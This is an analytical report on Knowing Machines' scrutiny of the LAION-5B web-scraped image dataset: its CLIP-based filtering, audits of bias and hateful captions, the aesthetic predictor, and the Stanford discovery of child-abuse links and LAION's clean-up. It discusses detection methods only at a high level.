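# Knowing Machines and the scrutiny of LAION's web-scraped image datasets

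## What are Knowing Machines and LAION-5B?

Knowing Machines is a research project about training datasets, the collections of text, images and other records that machine learning systems learn from. Kate Crawford, a scholar of artificial intelligence at the University of Southern California, leads it. The datasets its members have studied include LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION published the index in 2022, and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained their model on parts of it.

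The project's best-known work on LAION-5B is a visual investigation, "Models All the Way Down". Open Future's *Seeing like an algorithm* (2024) drew attention to it on 27 March. By then others had been examining LAION's data for more than two years, and their work is the baseline for judging what Knowing Machines changed.

### The project and its method

Crawford leads the project with Mike Ananny, who teaches communication and journalism at USC, and Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University (NYU). Knowing Machines lists other team members from several professions. Christo Buschek is a programmer and data journalist who won a Pulitzer Prize in 2021 for work on the mass incarceration of Uighurs in China. Vladan Joler is an artist and researcher who maps technical systems. Sasha Luccioni is a research scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The team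 also includes technology lawyers, doctoral students and an audio producer who hosts the project's podcast.

Knowing Machines has interviewed 18 people who make datasets, proposed a framework for withdrawing datasets that should no longer circulate, and contributed to a court brief in a case against the facial recognition company Clearview AI. A guide by Ciston (2023) gives students, journalists and developers practical advice on working with datasets they didn't make.

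The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funds Knowing Machines, though the exact sum is uncertain. In 2019 the foundation gave NYU $1,999,053 for three years of work by Crawford, Schultz and Meredith Whittaker on the history and design of influential AI datasets (Sloan Foundation, 2019). Crawford and Whittaker had co-founded NYU's AI Now Institute, whose *Announcing AI Now's Data Genesis Program* describes a Sloan-funded plan with much the same aim. The name Knowing Machines does not appear in the grant entry, so the connection is inferred from the shared people, funder and subject.

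The method predates the project, as Crawford began examining training datasets with the artist Trevor Paglen in 2016 or 2017 (she has given both dates). In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2021) called the approach an "archeology of datasets". They divided a training set into its overall taxonomy, the classes within it and the individual labelled images, and asked what the makers had assumed at each level. Their main case was ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that paid online workers had sorted into over 20,000 categories, at an average of 50 images a minute. Of those categories, 2,833 described people, some by occupation and others with insults or moral judgments. One photograph of a child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person".

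To show what such labels could do, Crawford and Paglen trained a classifier on only the "person" categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. When a visitor uploaded a picture, the software looked for a face and returned the picture with a label on it. The demonstration is weaker evidence about ordinary ImageNet models. As Crawford and Paglen acknowledge, developers typically used ImageNet to recognise objects, and the subset used in its well-known annual competition left out the "person" categories.

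LAION-5B poses a different problem for this approach. ImageNet had a taxonomy that people wrote and labels that people applied, so a critic could read them. LAION-5B has neither. Its captions come from web pages, and software decided which ones to keep. It is also far too big to look through. Crawford, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, a collection of essays by members of the project, worked out that at ten seconds an image a viewer would need four and a half years for ImageNet and 1,584 years for LAION-5B. (That figure assumes five billion images; for the full 5.85 billion it is about 1,850 years.)

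Crawford's essay is undated but probably from mid-2023, since she mentions an event of April 2023 and Buschek's companion essay is dated July 2023. She argues that AI developers have pursued scale and neglected the content of their data. As a result, she says, Stable Diffusion produces racial and gender stereotypes, companies take artists' work without asking, and low-paid workers clean up toxic results. She thinks more attention to training data could reduce or prevent these problems. The essay is more a statement of purpose than a finding. Crawford does not test how much of a model's behaviour comes from its data, and the complaint about artists' work would stand even if the data were otherwise flawless.

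To make large datasets easier to examine, the project used see:set, a tool Buschek designed to turn them into searchable galleries. In another essay, Buschek describes a system for storing and querying data, which users can also access through spreadsheets or export to other programs. Buschek also recommends an adversarial stance, in which investigators ask questions the dataset's makers did not ask, check the answers, and revise the questions. This work produced an essay by Luccioni in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. Luccioni counted nine versions of ImageNet in use, so two models "trained on ImageNet" may have learned from different pictures.

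By July 2023 the team had used see:set on ten datasets totaling 80 million data points. That is less than 1.5% of the number of entries in LAION-5B, so the tool could have covered only a small part of LAION-5B by then.

### How LAION built the dataset

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe the construction in enough detail to follow it step by step.

LAION started from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has saved copies of web pages since 2008. A recent monthly snapshot holds around 3 billion pages. LAION's software searched the archive's metadata for images with alt text, the description a web page's author can attach to an image for screen readers and search engines. It paired each image's address with its alt text as a candidate for the dataset. A language detector then sorted the alt texts into English, other languages, and no clear language.

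Next, about 300 small cloud machines downloaded the images. The team discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with files that looked malicious, oversized or redundant.

The decisive step used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP converts an image into a vector *u* (a long list of numbers) and a caption into a vector *v*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

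similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A higher score means that, by CLIP's lights, the words fit the picture better. LAION set its similarity threshold at 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for all others, and dropped everything below. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. The survivors fell into three subsets:

| Subset | Image-text pairs |
|---|---|
| English (LAION-2B-en) | 2.32 billion |
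| Over 100 other languages | 2.26 billion |
| No clearly detected language | 1.27 billion |

So a single model, CLIP, did most of the selecting. Schuhmann and colleagues concede that by curating with CLIP they also took on its flaws and biases. They used a small version because OpenAI had not released the larger ones when they began, and they expected it to let through some mismatched pairs and throw out some good ones. Relying on CLIP is also awkward for an open dataset, because OpenAI never published the 400 million pairs on which it trained the model.

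LAION also used classifiers to give each image two scores between 0 and 1, one for the likelihood of a watermark and one for sexual content. The second classifier flagged 3% of the images, or roughly 175 million. LAION tagged most of this material and left it in, arguing that researchers who study dataset curation need to see it and that users could filter it themselves. But it tried to remove illegal content using CLIP, and Stanford researchers later found that the dataset still contained links to child sexual abuse material.

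LAION released a set of tables. Each row contains an image's web address, caption, dimensions, CLIP score and the two classifier scores. The images themselves remain on the web, and anyone who wants to train a model on them has to download them.

### Why LAION released it, and who used it

Schuhmann and colleagues said they released LAION-5B to widen access. CLIP and its successors had learned from hundreds of millions or billions of image-text pairs, but no company had published its collection. Research was therefore concentrated in a few industrial laboratories, and outsiders could not check what the models had learned from. LAION-5B was meant to let others train such models and audit the data. The dataset did work for training. A CLIP model that the team trained on LAION-2B-en correctly classified 75.2% of ImageNet test images without any ImageNet training, compared with 75.6% for OpenAI's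 original model of the same size.

When they released LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended it for academic research only, and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of how the resulting models behaved. The warning had no visible effect on the dataset's most prominent users, the developers of Stable Diffusion. They trained their model on LAION-2B-en, a high-resolution subset and LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of images that another model predicted people would like, and released it to the public in August 2022. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face both helped fund LAION.

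Few well-known image generators besides Stable Diffusion and its variants are confirmed to have been trained on LAION-5B. Google trained Imagen on data from LAION-400M, the smaller dataset LAION had released earlier, and not on LAION-5B. OpenAI has disclosed little about DALL-E 2's training data.

### Audits before the investigation

The first serious audit appeared in October 2021, before LAION-5B existed. *Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes*, by Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe, examined both the images and the alt text in LAION-400M and found explicit images, pornography and demeaning stereotypes. The paper also pointed out that alt text often describes its picture poorly.

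Schuhmann and colleagues cite this audit as an example of the outside investigations that led them to improve the tagging of inappropriate content in LAION-5B and to add the watermark scores. Critics had thus changed how LAION built its data more than two years before "Models All the Way Down" came out.

Two years later Birhane and Prabhu returned with a larger team and a narrower question: does a bigger dataset contain proportionally more hateful text? Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), compared the captions of LAION-400M with those of LAION-2B-en. They drew 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up the two datasets, which gave 3.2 million from the smaller and 12.8 million from the larger. An open-source language tool called pysentimiento then gave every caption three probabilities: that it was hateful, that it targeted a particular group, and that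 it was aggressive. The team's measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions whose probability exceeds a chosen cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, counting a caption that failed on any of the three, they found:

| Dataset | Hate Content Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.298% | 0.292–0.304% |
| LAION-2B-en | 0.344% | 0.341–0.347% |

Birhane and colleagues summarise this as a rise of nearly 12%. This relative increase is a cautious figure because they measured from the top of the first interval to the bottom of the second. The midpoints differ by about 15%. In absolute terms, the larger dataset has around five more such captions in every 10,000. Its rate of 0.344% amounts to about 8 million of its 2.32 billion captions.

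The difference between the two datasets looks solid, because the larger one had the higher rate at every cut-off the team tried. It is much less clear whether scale caused the difference. LAION also lowered its similarity threshold for English from 0.3 to 0.28 between the two releases and may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl, and Birhane and colleagues suggest both as possible explanations. Two datasets are not enough to separate these causes. The measure is also rough. One of their examples, a political headline about taxes and illegal immigrants, got a hatefulness score of 0.902, which many readers would dispute. The team asks other researchers to repeat the analysis with different tools.

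Birhane and colleagues also removed every pair whose image LAION's classifier had scored at 0.5 or above for unsafe content, the cut-off LAION recommended. Of the remaining captions, 0.24% were still rated as probably hateful, a more important result for anyone who relied on LAION's tags. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women but were paired with inoffensive images. LAION's classifier scored only the images, so it could not detect them.

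Luccioni, of Knowing Machines, co-wrote this audit with four others. The paper lists her affiliation as Hugging Face and does not present the work as a Knowing Machines product, but her involvement means that the project and the outside audits were not wholly separate.

### Search tools for artists and the public

People without a research budget could also examine the data through LAION's own search page, where they could enter words or an image and see the nearest matches.

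Within two weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, the programmer Simon Willison and the writer Andy Baio had built another search tool. In *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, Willison (2022) explains that they loaded 12,096,835 entries from LAION-Aesthetics into a database that anyone could search by keyword. They also counted the websites the images came from. Pinterest's image server supplied 1,043,949, almost 9% of the sample, followed by the art-print shop Fine Art America and the stock-photo site 123RF. Within days, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had mentioned Baio's analysis of the sample, which included counts for named artists and celebrities. The tool was offline by 20 December 2023, when Willison added a note saying so without giving a reason.

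Have I Been Trained lets people check whether their own work is in LAION-5B. They type in a name or upload a picture, and the site returns the closest matches in the dataset. The musician Holly Herndon announced it on 14 September 2022 on behalf of Spawning, a group of artists who build tools for controlling the use of creative work in AI training. For *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI* (2022), a PetaPixel reporter tried the site with one of his published photographs and got a 97% match, then found other frames from the same shoot. This showed that the photographs were in LAION-5B. He took it as proof that image generators had used his work, but Stable Diffusion's developers had used only parts of the dataset.

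Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* explains that users who find their own images on the site can also add them to a Do Not Train Registry, a list of works for AI developers to leave out of training. The registry protects an image only if a developer consults it before training, and it could not affect the copies of Stable Diffusion already in circulation.

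## What did Knowing Machines find in LAION-5B, and does it hold up?

Willison and Baio had searched about 12 million entries from one subset of LAION's data. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Jer Thorp, an artist who works with data, counted across all 5.85 billion entries. They argue that LAION-5B reflects search engines, online shops and a chain of other models more than how people see the world.

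Knowing Machines published the data behind its investigation on GitHub, and the main percentages follow from the counts it gives. Some of its interpretation and a few of its factual claims are weaker, and one of those claims is unfair to LAION.

### Source sites and alt text

Pinterest supplied nearly 155 million of the pairs, or about one in forty. Another 140 million came from the online-shop platform Shopify and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing PowerPoint slides. Together, the three sites supplied about 6% of the dataset, so its sources were very spread out.

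Buschek and Thorp think these sites supplied so many of the images partly because they host so many and partly because of their alt text, which LAION required. SlidePlayer seems to fill it in automatically with words from the slides. Pinterest takes its captions from alt text, which gave users a reason to write it. Shopify sellers write it to rank higher on Google. So the captions in LAION-5B often contain the text that a site's owner wants an algorithm to read.

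Schuhmann and colleagues had already made the general point in 2022, when they warned that alt text might be search-engine spam or an incoherent list of keywords. Buschek and Thorp's explanation for each site is new, but they did not compare the sites' shares of LAION-5B with their shares of Common Crawl, so the sites' size alone might account for their ranking.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) provide a partial test in *Who's in and who's out?* They applied a CLIP filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, another collection drawn from Common Crawl, and kept the best-scoring 30%. Then they compared the share of each kind of pair that survived, or its pass rate. Stock-photo and e-commerce sites dominated the highest pass rates, which fits the argument about commerce. Pinterest had plenty of images but not a high pass rate. If Pinterest's alt text helped, it probably did so by getting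 images into the pool, before CLIP scored them.

### Languages

Buschek and Thorp also compared the number of captions in each language with the number of people who speak it. English has 1.6 captions per speaker, Dutch 3 and Icelandic 7. Russian has about one, French one for every two speakers, and Swahili one for every 35.

Buschek and Thorp found that mislabelled captions probably explain why the Icelandic figure looks odd. LAION had sorted captions with CLD3, a Google language detector, which labelled 34,270,773 of them as Luxembourgish, a language only about 300,000 people speak. When Buschek and Thorp looked at a set of these captions, most were in English or something else. Their Swahili ratio implies about 2 million Swahili captions, so captions labelled Luxembourgish outnumber Swahili ones by roughly 17 to one.

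This is one of their most useful findings, because Schuhmann and colleagues had presented the multilingual data as an opportunity for research on low-resource languages, and anyone using it that way needed to know that the language labels could be badly wrong. But the captions-per-speaker figures rely on the same language detector, so they are also unreliable, especially for small languages.

Buschek and Thorp also misstate the Luxembourgish share as one caption for every 114 images, when their totals give one in 171. Dividing the captions by the number of speakers gives 114, so they probably put the wrong label on a correct calculation.

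They also claim that models trained on LAION-5B value English more than all other languages combined. The counts are close, at 2.32 billion pairs for English and 2.26 billion for the other languages. Correcting the mislabelled English captions would widen the gap. But a count of captions doesn't measure what a model values, and they did not test a model.

Hong and colleagues measured how filtering changes the balance of languages. English made up 35.5% of their sample and passed the filter 48% of the time, compared with 30% overall, which would raise its share to about 57% after filtering. LAION's multilingual subset may have a similar Western bias, as they suggest, but their result is weak evidence for it because they used OpenAI's English-trained CLIP on every language, whereas LAION scored its non-English captions with a separate multilingual version.

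### What a change of 0.01 would have done

Buschek and Thorp counted the pairs within 0.01 of LAION's lower limits (0.28 for English, 0.26 for the rest) and found 937,489,831:

937,489,831 / 5,850,000,000 ≈ 0.16

So with limits of 0.29 and 0.27, LAION would have released about 4.91 billion pairs instead of 5.85 billion.

A small increase in the limits removes so many pairs because the scores cluster near the bottom of the range. Only 22,645 pairs in the whole dataset score above 0.5, so nearly all pairs lie in a band about 0.24 wide. The lowest 0.01 of that band, about 4% of its width, holds 16% of the pairs. Lowering the limits would presumably have added hundreds of millions more, though this is an inference because LAION discarded the pairs that scored below them.

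The example shows that the dataset's size is very sensitive to the similarity threshold. It leaves open whether a model trained on the smaller version would behave differently, and the lost pairs would have been the ones with the lowest CLIP scores.

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that selection matters. It introduces a benchmark in which participants must keep the model, training code and computing budget fixed, and compete by changing the data. A CLIP model trained on the team's best selection, DataComp-1B, classified 79.2% of ImageNet test images correctly. The same kind of model trained on LAION-2B-en with the same computing budget classified 73.1% correctly, although LAION's set was larger (2.3 billion pairs against 1.4 billion). The best filter added 6.9 percentage points compared with no filtering. These are much bigger interventions than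 moving a threshold by 0.01, but they support the broader claim that rules for choosing data shape the models trained on it.

Buschek and Thorp overreach when they write that the content of the images plays "no role at all" in which images stay in the dataset. CLIP compares each image with its caption, so content affects every score. In their own examples, the pairs scoring above 0.46 are mostly pictures of words whose alt text repeats those words. It would be fairer to say that nobody looked at an image and decided whether it belonged.

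### Models that choose data for other models

The investigation's title refers to a chain of dependence in which OpenAI's undisclosed data shaped CLIP, and CLIP shaped LAION-5B. According to Buschek and Thorp, LAION chose a threshold by training another model on a fraction of its data and comparing the results with benchmarks such as ImageNet, where a third model, ResNet50, had set the standard. Any blind spot in CLIP can carry over to LAION-5B and to the image generators that other developers trained on it.

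Volunteers rated images that included some made by an early version of Stable Diffusion. LAION used the ratings to train the predictor that picked LAION-Aesthetics, which then became training data for the public version of Stable Diffusion. Crawford had earlier asked which perspectives and aesthetics such a "recursive loop" would reinforce, and LAION-Aesthetics is a concrete case.

LAION had already conceded that its data inherited CLIP's biases. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that filtering by similarity might also make those biases worse, citing examples from Birhane's first audit in which CLIP scored a malicious caption above a harmless one. Buschek and Thorp added a clear account of the whole chain, with numbers, for people who would never read the appendix.

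"All the way down" is an exaggeration, though. Paid workers labelled ImageNet, and hobbyists rated the pictures behind LAION-Aesthetics, so at least two branches start with human judgments. The argument also shows only that bias can pass from one model to the next. Finding out how much passes requires measuring what CLIP discards.

### Whom the filter excludes

Hong and colleagues found that, in CommonPool, captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people had much lower pass rates than captions with other identity terms.

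For the images, they ran a sample of 100,000 through Amazon's face-analysis software and kept the 11,000 or so in which it found exactly one face. The software classed 42.1% more of these images as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. They call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that filtering removes a larger share of the data from groups that were already scarce.

Because such software makes mistakes, they also tried matching faces to a reference set of people who had reported their own gender and race. Images matched to men still passed more often than those matched to women, but the gap was smaller, at 28% to 25%. Images matched to Asian faces had the lowest pass rate. Those matched to Black faces did better than those matched to white faces, even though white faces made up two-thirds of the sample, so CLIP does not simply favour the largest group.

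Hong and colleagues caution that images of one group may come from websites with better alt text, in which case even an unbiased filter would keep more of them. They also used a larger CLIP model than LAION did. The study makes it likely that CLIP skewed LAION-5B in similar ways, but its exact percentages apply only to CommonPool.

### Whose taste shaped LAION-Aesthetics?

To build LAION-Aesthetics, LAION trained its predictor on images that people had scored from 1 to 10. It then ran the predictor over the English pairs and released subsets with different minimum scores. Buschek and Thorp traced the training scores to three collections.

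One contained logos. Another was Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a set of AI-generated pictures rated by users of the chat platform Discord. Its creators admit that a "handful of users" gave most of the ratings. The third was Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), which consists of photographs and votes from DPChallenge, a site for amateur photography contests. The 50 most active reviewers on DPChallenge had written more than 7.5 million reviews, and of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Buschek and Thorp conclude that a very small group had an outsized influence on what image generators treat as attractive, and they single out a 65-year-old mechanical engineer in Wisconsin.

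Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined the same three collections in more detail:

| Collection | Images used | Source of the scores | Mean ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | DPChallenge members | 210.1 |
| SAC | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 volunteers | 1.48 |

In SAC, the 50 most active raters gave 87.4% of all ratings, so the claim about a small group holds there. The claim is much weaker for DPChallenge. The figures in the table imply about 54 million ratings in AVA, and the top 50 reviewers can have given at most 14% of them. The engineer in Wisconsin cast one of roughly 200 votes on any photograph he rated.

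A small group did have a large influence, but for a different reason. The predictor learned from each image's average score, so a picture rated by one person counted as much as a photograph with 200 votes. SAC and the logos make up 40% of the training images, and at most 312 people scored them.

Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, had more influence on the predictor than any of the raters. Taylor and colleagues found an unlisted video in which he explains how he built it on his own. He chose its design by looking at the results, and decided how to combine the three collections according to his "subjective taste". He also asked for volunteers to improve it. By January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

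Taylor and colleagues then tested what kinds of images the predictor rates highly, which Buschek and Thorp had not done. They used it to score 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common cut-off for "high-quality" images. None of the 13,054 images from the Islamic department reached it, nor did any of the 6,191 from the department that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. At the museum-wide rate, about nine images from the first department and four from the second would have reached it.

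Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", but the museum data fit another explanation about as well. The predictor clearly scores flat, realistic pictures higher than objects, and the museum's departments differ greatly in how many of each they hold. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works reached 6.5 either, and that department had the lowest median score. No works from medieval art or arms and armour reached 6.5, but 60 Japanese woodblock prints did. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in holdings may be part of the reason. Separating the two explanations would require comparing paintings with paintings across cultures.

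A second test, on 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, shows the preference for realism more clearly. The predictor gave a score of 6.5 or higher to 208 of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, and to one of the 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high.

In LAION-Aesthetics, images whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to score 6.5 or higher, while those mentioning men were less likely to. This is evidence of a skew in the data, but Taylor and colleagues did not train a generator to test how much of that skew would appear in its images.

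### Errors about CommonPool and other details

The most serious mistake in the investigation comes at the end. Buschek and Thorp note that LAION-5B had been offline since Stanford researchers reported child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023. They add that "in the meantime" its developers had released CommonPool, with 12.8 billion pairs. A reader would naturally conclude that LAION had responded to the discovery by publishing a dataset more than twice as big.

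CommonPool came out eight months before the Stanford findings. Crawford dates its release to April 2023 in her essay for the same project. LAION did not make it alone. Gadre and 33 co-authors came from 13 institutions, including the University of Washington, Apple and Google Research, and only five of them list LAION as an affiliation.

CommonPool also differs from LAION-5B in purpose. It is meant for others to test their own filters on, so its makers attached CLIP scores but did not use them to discard pairs. They did remove about 19% of the downloaded pairs because automatic classifiers had flagged the text or image as unsafe, and they blurred the faces they detected. Hong and colleagues still found sexually explicit text in 211 of the 400,000 pairs they sampled.

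Several smaller claims also need correcting:

- Buschek and Thorp call a subset of 600 million images the smallest version of LAION-Aesthetics. Taylor and colleagues describe one of about 625,000, roughly a thousandth of the size, which researchers often use for fine-tuning.
- They count 15,000 logos among the predictor's training images, where Taylor and colleagues found 26,730.
- They describe Common Crawl as covering 3 billion websites. The figure refers to web pages.
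- They say LAION is alone in AI in publishing its datasets, but the CommonPool index is public too.
- They state that Midjourney used LAION-Aesthetics, without showing how they know. Taylor and colleagues note that developers have become reluctant to disclose their training data.

None of these affects the threshold calculation or the finding about Luxembourgish. The CommonPool error matters more because it misrepresents what LAION did after the Stanford report.

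### Uptake in research

The advocacy group Open Future promoted the investigation soon after it appeared, but three later studies on closely related questions do not cite it. Hong and colleagues compare their findings on source websites with Baio's 2022 analysis. They published the same year as the investigation and may have had little time to consider it.

In *The Computational Approach To Aesthetics*, Itävuori (2025) examined LAION-Aesthetics from the perspective of museums. A search of one subset for the Tate's web address returned 354 images, 32 of them works by Turner. Itävuori also traced the predictor to DPChallenge and objected that it treats the taste of North American hobby photographers as universal. Buschek and Thorp had made nearly the same criticism a year earlier.

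The omission is most striking in the 2026 audit. Taylor and colleagues credit "some humanistic research" with criticising how LAION trained the predictor, citing Itävuori and one other author. Their 112 references include neither the investigation nor Knowing Machines.

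## What did the Stanford report find, and how did LAION respond?

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, more than three months before "Models All the Way Down" appeared. David Thiel, who had found the links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which worked to reduce harm from badly implemented technology. He had previously worked on security at Facebook.

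### The Stanford study

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, tried to measure how much CSAM itself had contributed to the models trained on LAION-5B. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, report that before this study, anti-abuse researchers had assumed image generators produced CSAM by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children.

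The work began with a tip. *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (404 Media, 2023) reports that the AI researcher Alex Champandard had come across an entry with a suspicious caption. Thiel told Hendrix, in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), that the outsider who approached Stanford had been unable to get anyone to act. The first sample Thiel's team checked produced no matches, and from about September 2023 they worked on a better method.

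Most American researchers cannot legally view CSAM, even to identify it, so Thiel relied on hash matching. Software computes a digital fingerprint of a file and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at the picture. His team mainly used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that can recognise a known image even after small changes. They also used exact fingerprints, which match only identical files, and software that looks for abuse images not yet on any list. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which can legally view the material, checked the suspected images.

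The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), or about 0.5% of LAION-5B. They picked the entries most likely to contain CSAM, so nobody can estimate the total by scaling up their result. Jones (2023), in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children*, adds that Stanford scanned only LAION's data for the report. The report therefore can't show whether LAION-5B was worse than other web-scraped datasets.

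### How many images?

404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances of illegal images, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008. Headlines about "thousands" of illegal pictures counted suspected cases as confirmed.

The origin of two other figures is less clear. The Verge's article *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) gives 1,679, and heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* gives 1,673. Stanford's repository lists seven modifications to the report between December 2023 and April 2024, so the figures may come from different versions. They may also count entries rather than unique images, since some images appeared in the dataset more than once. Neither explanation is confirmed.

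The report only partly answered Thiel's original question about the effect on models. It concedes that generators could produce abusive images just by combining concepts, and says that the CSAM "likely does still exert influence", but it did not measure that influence. Stability AI replied that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, and that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version Stanford criticised. But Thiel told Hendrix that the developers of the early versions had used a broad cross-section of the data, including explicit material, so their training data likely included some of the CSAM.

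The report recommended that anyone with a training set derived from LAION-5B delete it or have an intermediary clean it. It also recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, and that developers of future datasets check their images against lists of known CSAM, with help from child-protection bodies. Thiel thought LAION could have caught every known image this way while assembling the data. The report also questioned whether even harmless photographs of children belong in training data without their families' consent.

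### The withdrawal and the disclosure dispute

LAION took its datasets down the day before Stanford published its report. LAION (2023) called this a temporary step "in an abundance of caution" and said it had used "rigorous filters" against illegal content from the start. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that EU data protection law required the immediate deletion of the CSAM data. The Register reported that LAION planned to bring the datasets back in the second half of January 2024, but it did not release the revised version until 30 August.

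In the announcement of that version, LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION argued that Stanford should have warned it first, as security researchers normally do so that the affected organisation can fix a flaw before others exploit it. Gizmodo reported that LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy of the report. Both accounts could be true if the copy came through a journalist or arrived on the same day.

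The complaint seems fair, because with earlier notice LAION could have withdrawn the dataset weeks sooner. But the benefit would have been limited, since many people already had copies and Stanford had reported the image addresses to child-protection bodies that could get the pictures removed from the sites hosting them.

LAION had also been slow to act on an earlier warning. In 2021 one of its engineers wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove such links but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. 404 Media found that an engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied seven months later, saying the link was dead and they had removed it anyway because of its caption.

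### How LAION cleaned the data

LAION worked with C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that gets CSAM taken off the internet. The two organisations supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links, and Thiel sent further lists. LAION had already computed fingerprints for the images in LAION-5B in early 2023, to stop attackers from slipping altered images into the dataset. It could therefore compare the lists with its own fingerprints without opening any links.

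| Source of fingerprints | Number supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION says the total is 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. The three rows add up to 2,861, so 625 matches presumably appeared on more than one list, though LAION doesn't say so.

Removing only those links would have been dangerous because, as Thiel explained to Hendrix, a public record of the deletions would amount to a directory of the material. He concluded that the datasets needed a much bigger overhaul or should disappear. To avoid creating such a directory, LAION deleted tens of millions of other entries at the same time. Anyone with an old copy can clean it by keeping only the entries that are in the new release.

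Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions. For the "research" version, LAION removed about 65 million entries that its automatic filters flagged as suspicious. For the "research-safe" version, it removed about 176 million, including most of the sexual content. Users must state their affiliation to access either version, and LAION still advises against using them for commercial products.

In its announcement, LAION gives the new total as 5,526,641,167 pairs but does not specify which version this describes. The total is about 323 million lower than the original 5.85 billion, and LAION does not explain why the drop is much larger than either stated removal.

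The 65 million and 176 million figures look like estimates. LAION gives removal rates of 1.121% and 3.044%, which match its figures for the English data. Applying these rates to a rounded total of 5.8 billion produces almost exactly the two published numbers, so the true removals could be higher if the other languages lost a larger share. But the non-English data would have had to lose over 7% of its entries to close the gap, and LAION's original classifier had flagged only about 3% of all images as sexual. LAION says it checked every remaining link, so it may also have dropped entries it had no fingerprint for, but this is a guess because the announcement gives no count of them.

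### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM that its partners knew of in July 2024. It argues that many of the links are probably dead, so the number that still lead to illegal images must be lower. It also says the result refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links.

Elsewhere in the same announcement, LAION omits the limit to what its partners knew and gives 2,236 as the upper bound for suspected links in the original dataset. That broader claim doesn't follow, because hash matching finds only images that someone has already identified and listed, so it cannot establish a maximum for the rest.

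LAION's own counts suggest that it missed some listed images too. C3P's and IWF's fingerprints can account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 matches, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, came from Thiel's list alone, even though the other two lists were thousands of times longer. Some of these may be images that C3P never confirmed. Others are probably altered copies of known images, which PhotoDNA can recognise but the exact fingerprints LAION used would miss.

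A further 1,400 of Thiel's 3,114 fingerprints matched nothing in LAION's records. His report counted 3,226 suspected instances, which is close to the number of fingerprints, so his list may well have consisted of images he had found through LAION-5B. If so, LAION's method located only 55% of them.

Thiel's report calls its total "inherently a significant undercount". It attributes this to incomplete lists of known images, pictures that had gone offline, the lack of access to the images LAION originally processed, and classifiers that miss some images. About 30% of the links his team checked were dead, but those images could have been available when developers trained their models. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% higher than his team's, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times higher.

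If he meant the 1,008 validated instances, his range runs from about 2,000 to 5,000, which includes LAION's 2,236, and the two sides would disagree less than their language suggests. If he meant the 3,226 suspected ones, the range starts at about 6,500, well above LAION's figure, and the two sides do disagree.

LAION replied that about 1,228 of its 2,236 matches were very likely dead links, because Stanford had used the same information from C3P and found only 1,008 live ones. This assumes that Stanford would have found every live link, but Stanford had examined about 0.5% of the dataset and could have missed live links elsewhere.

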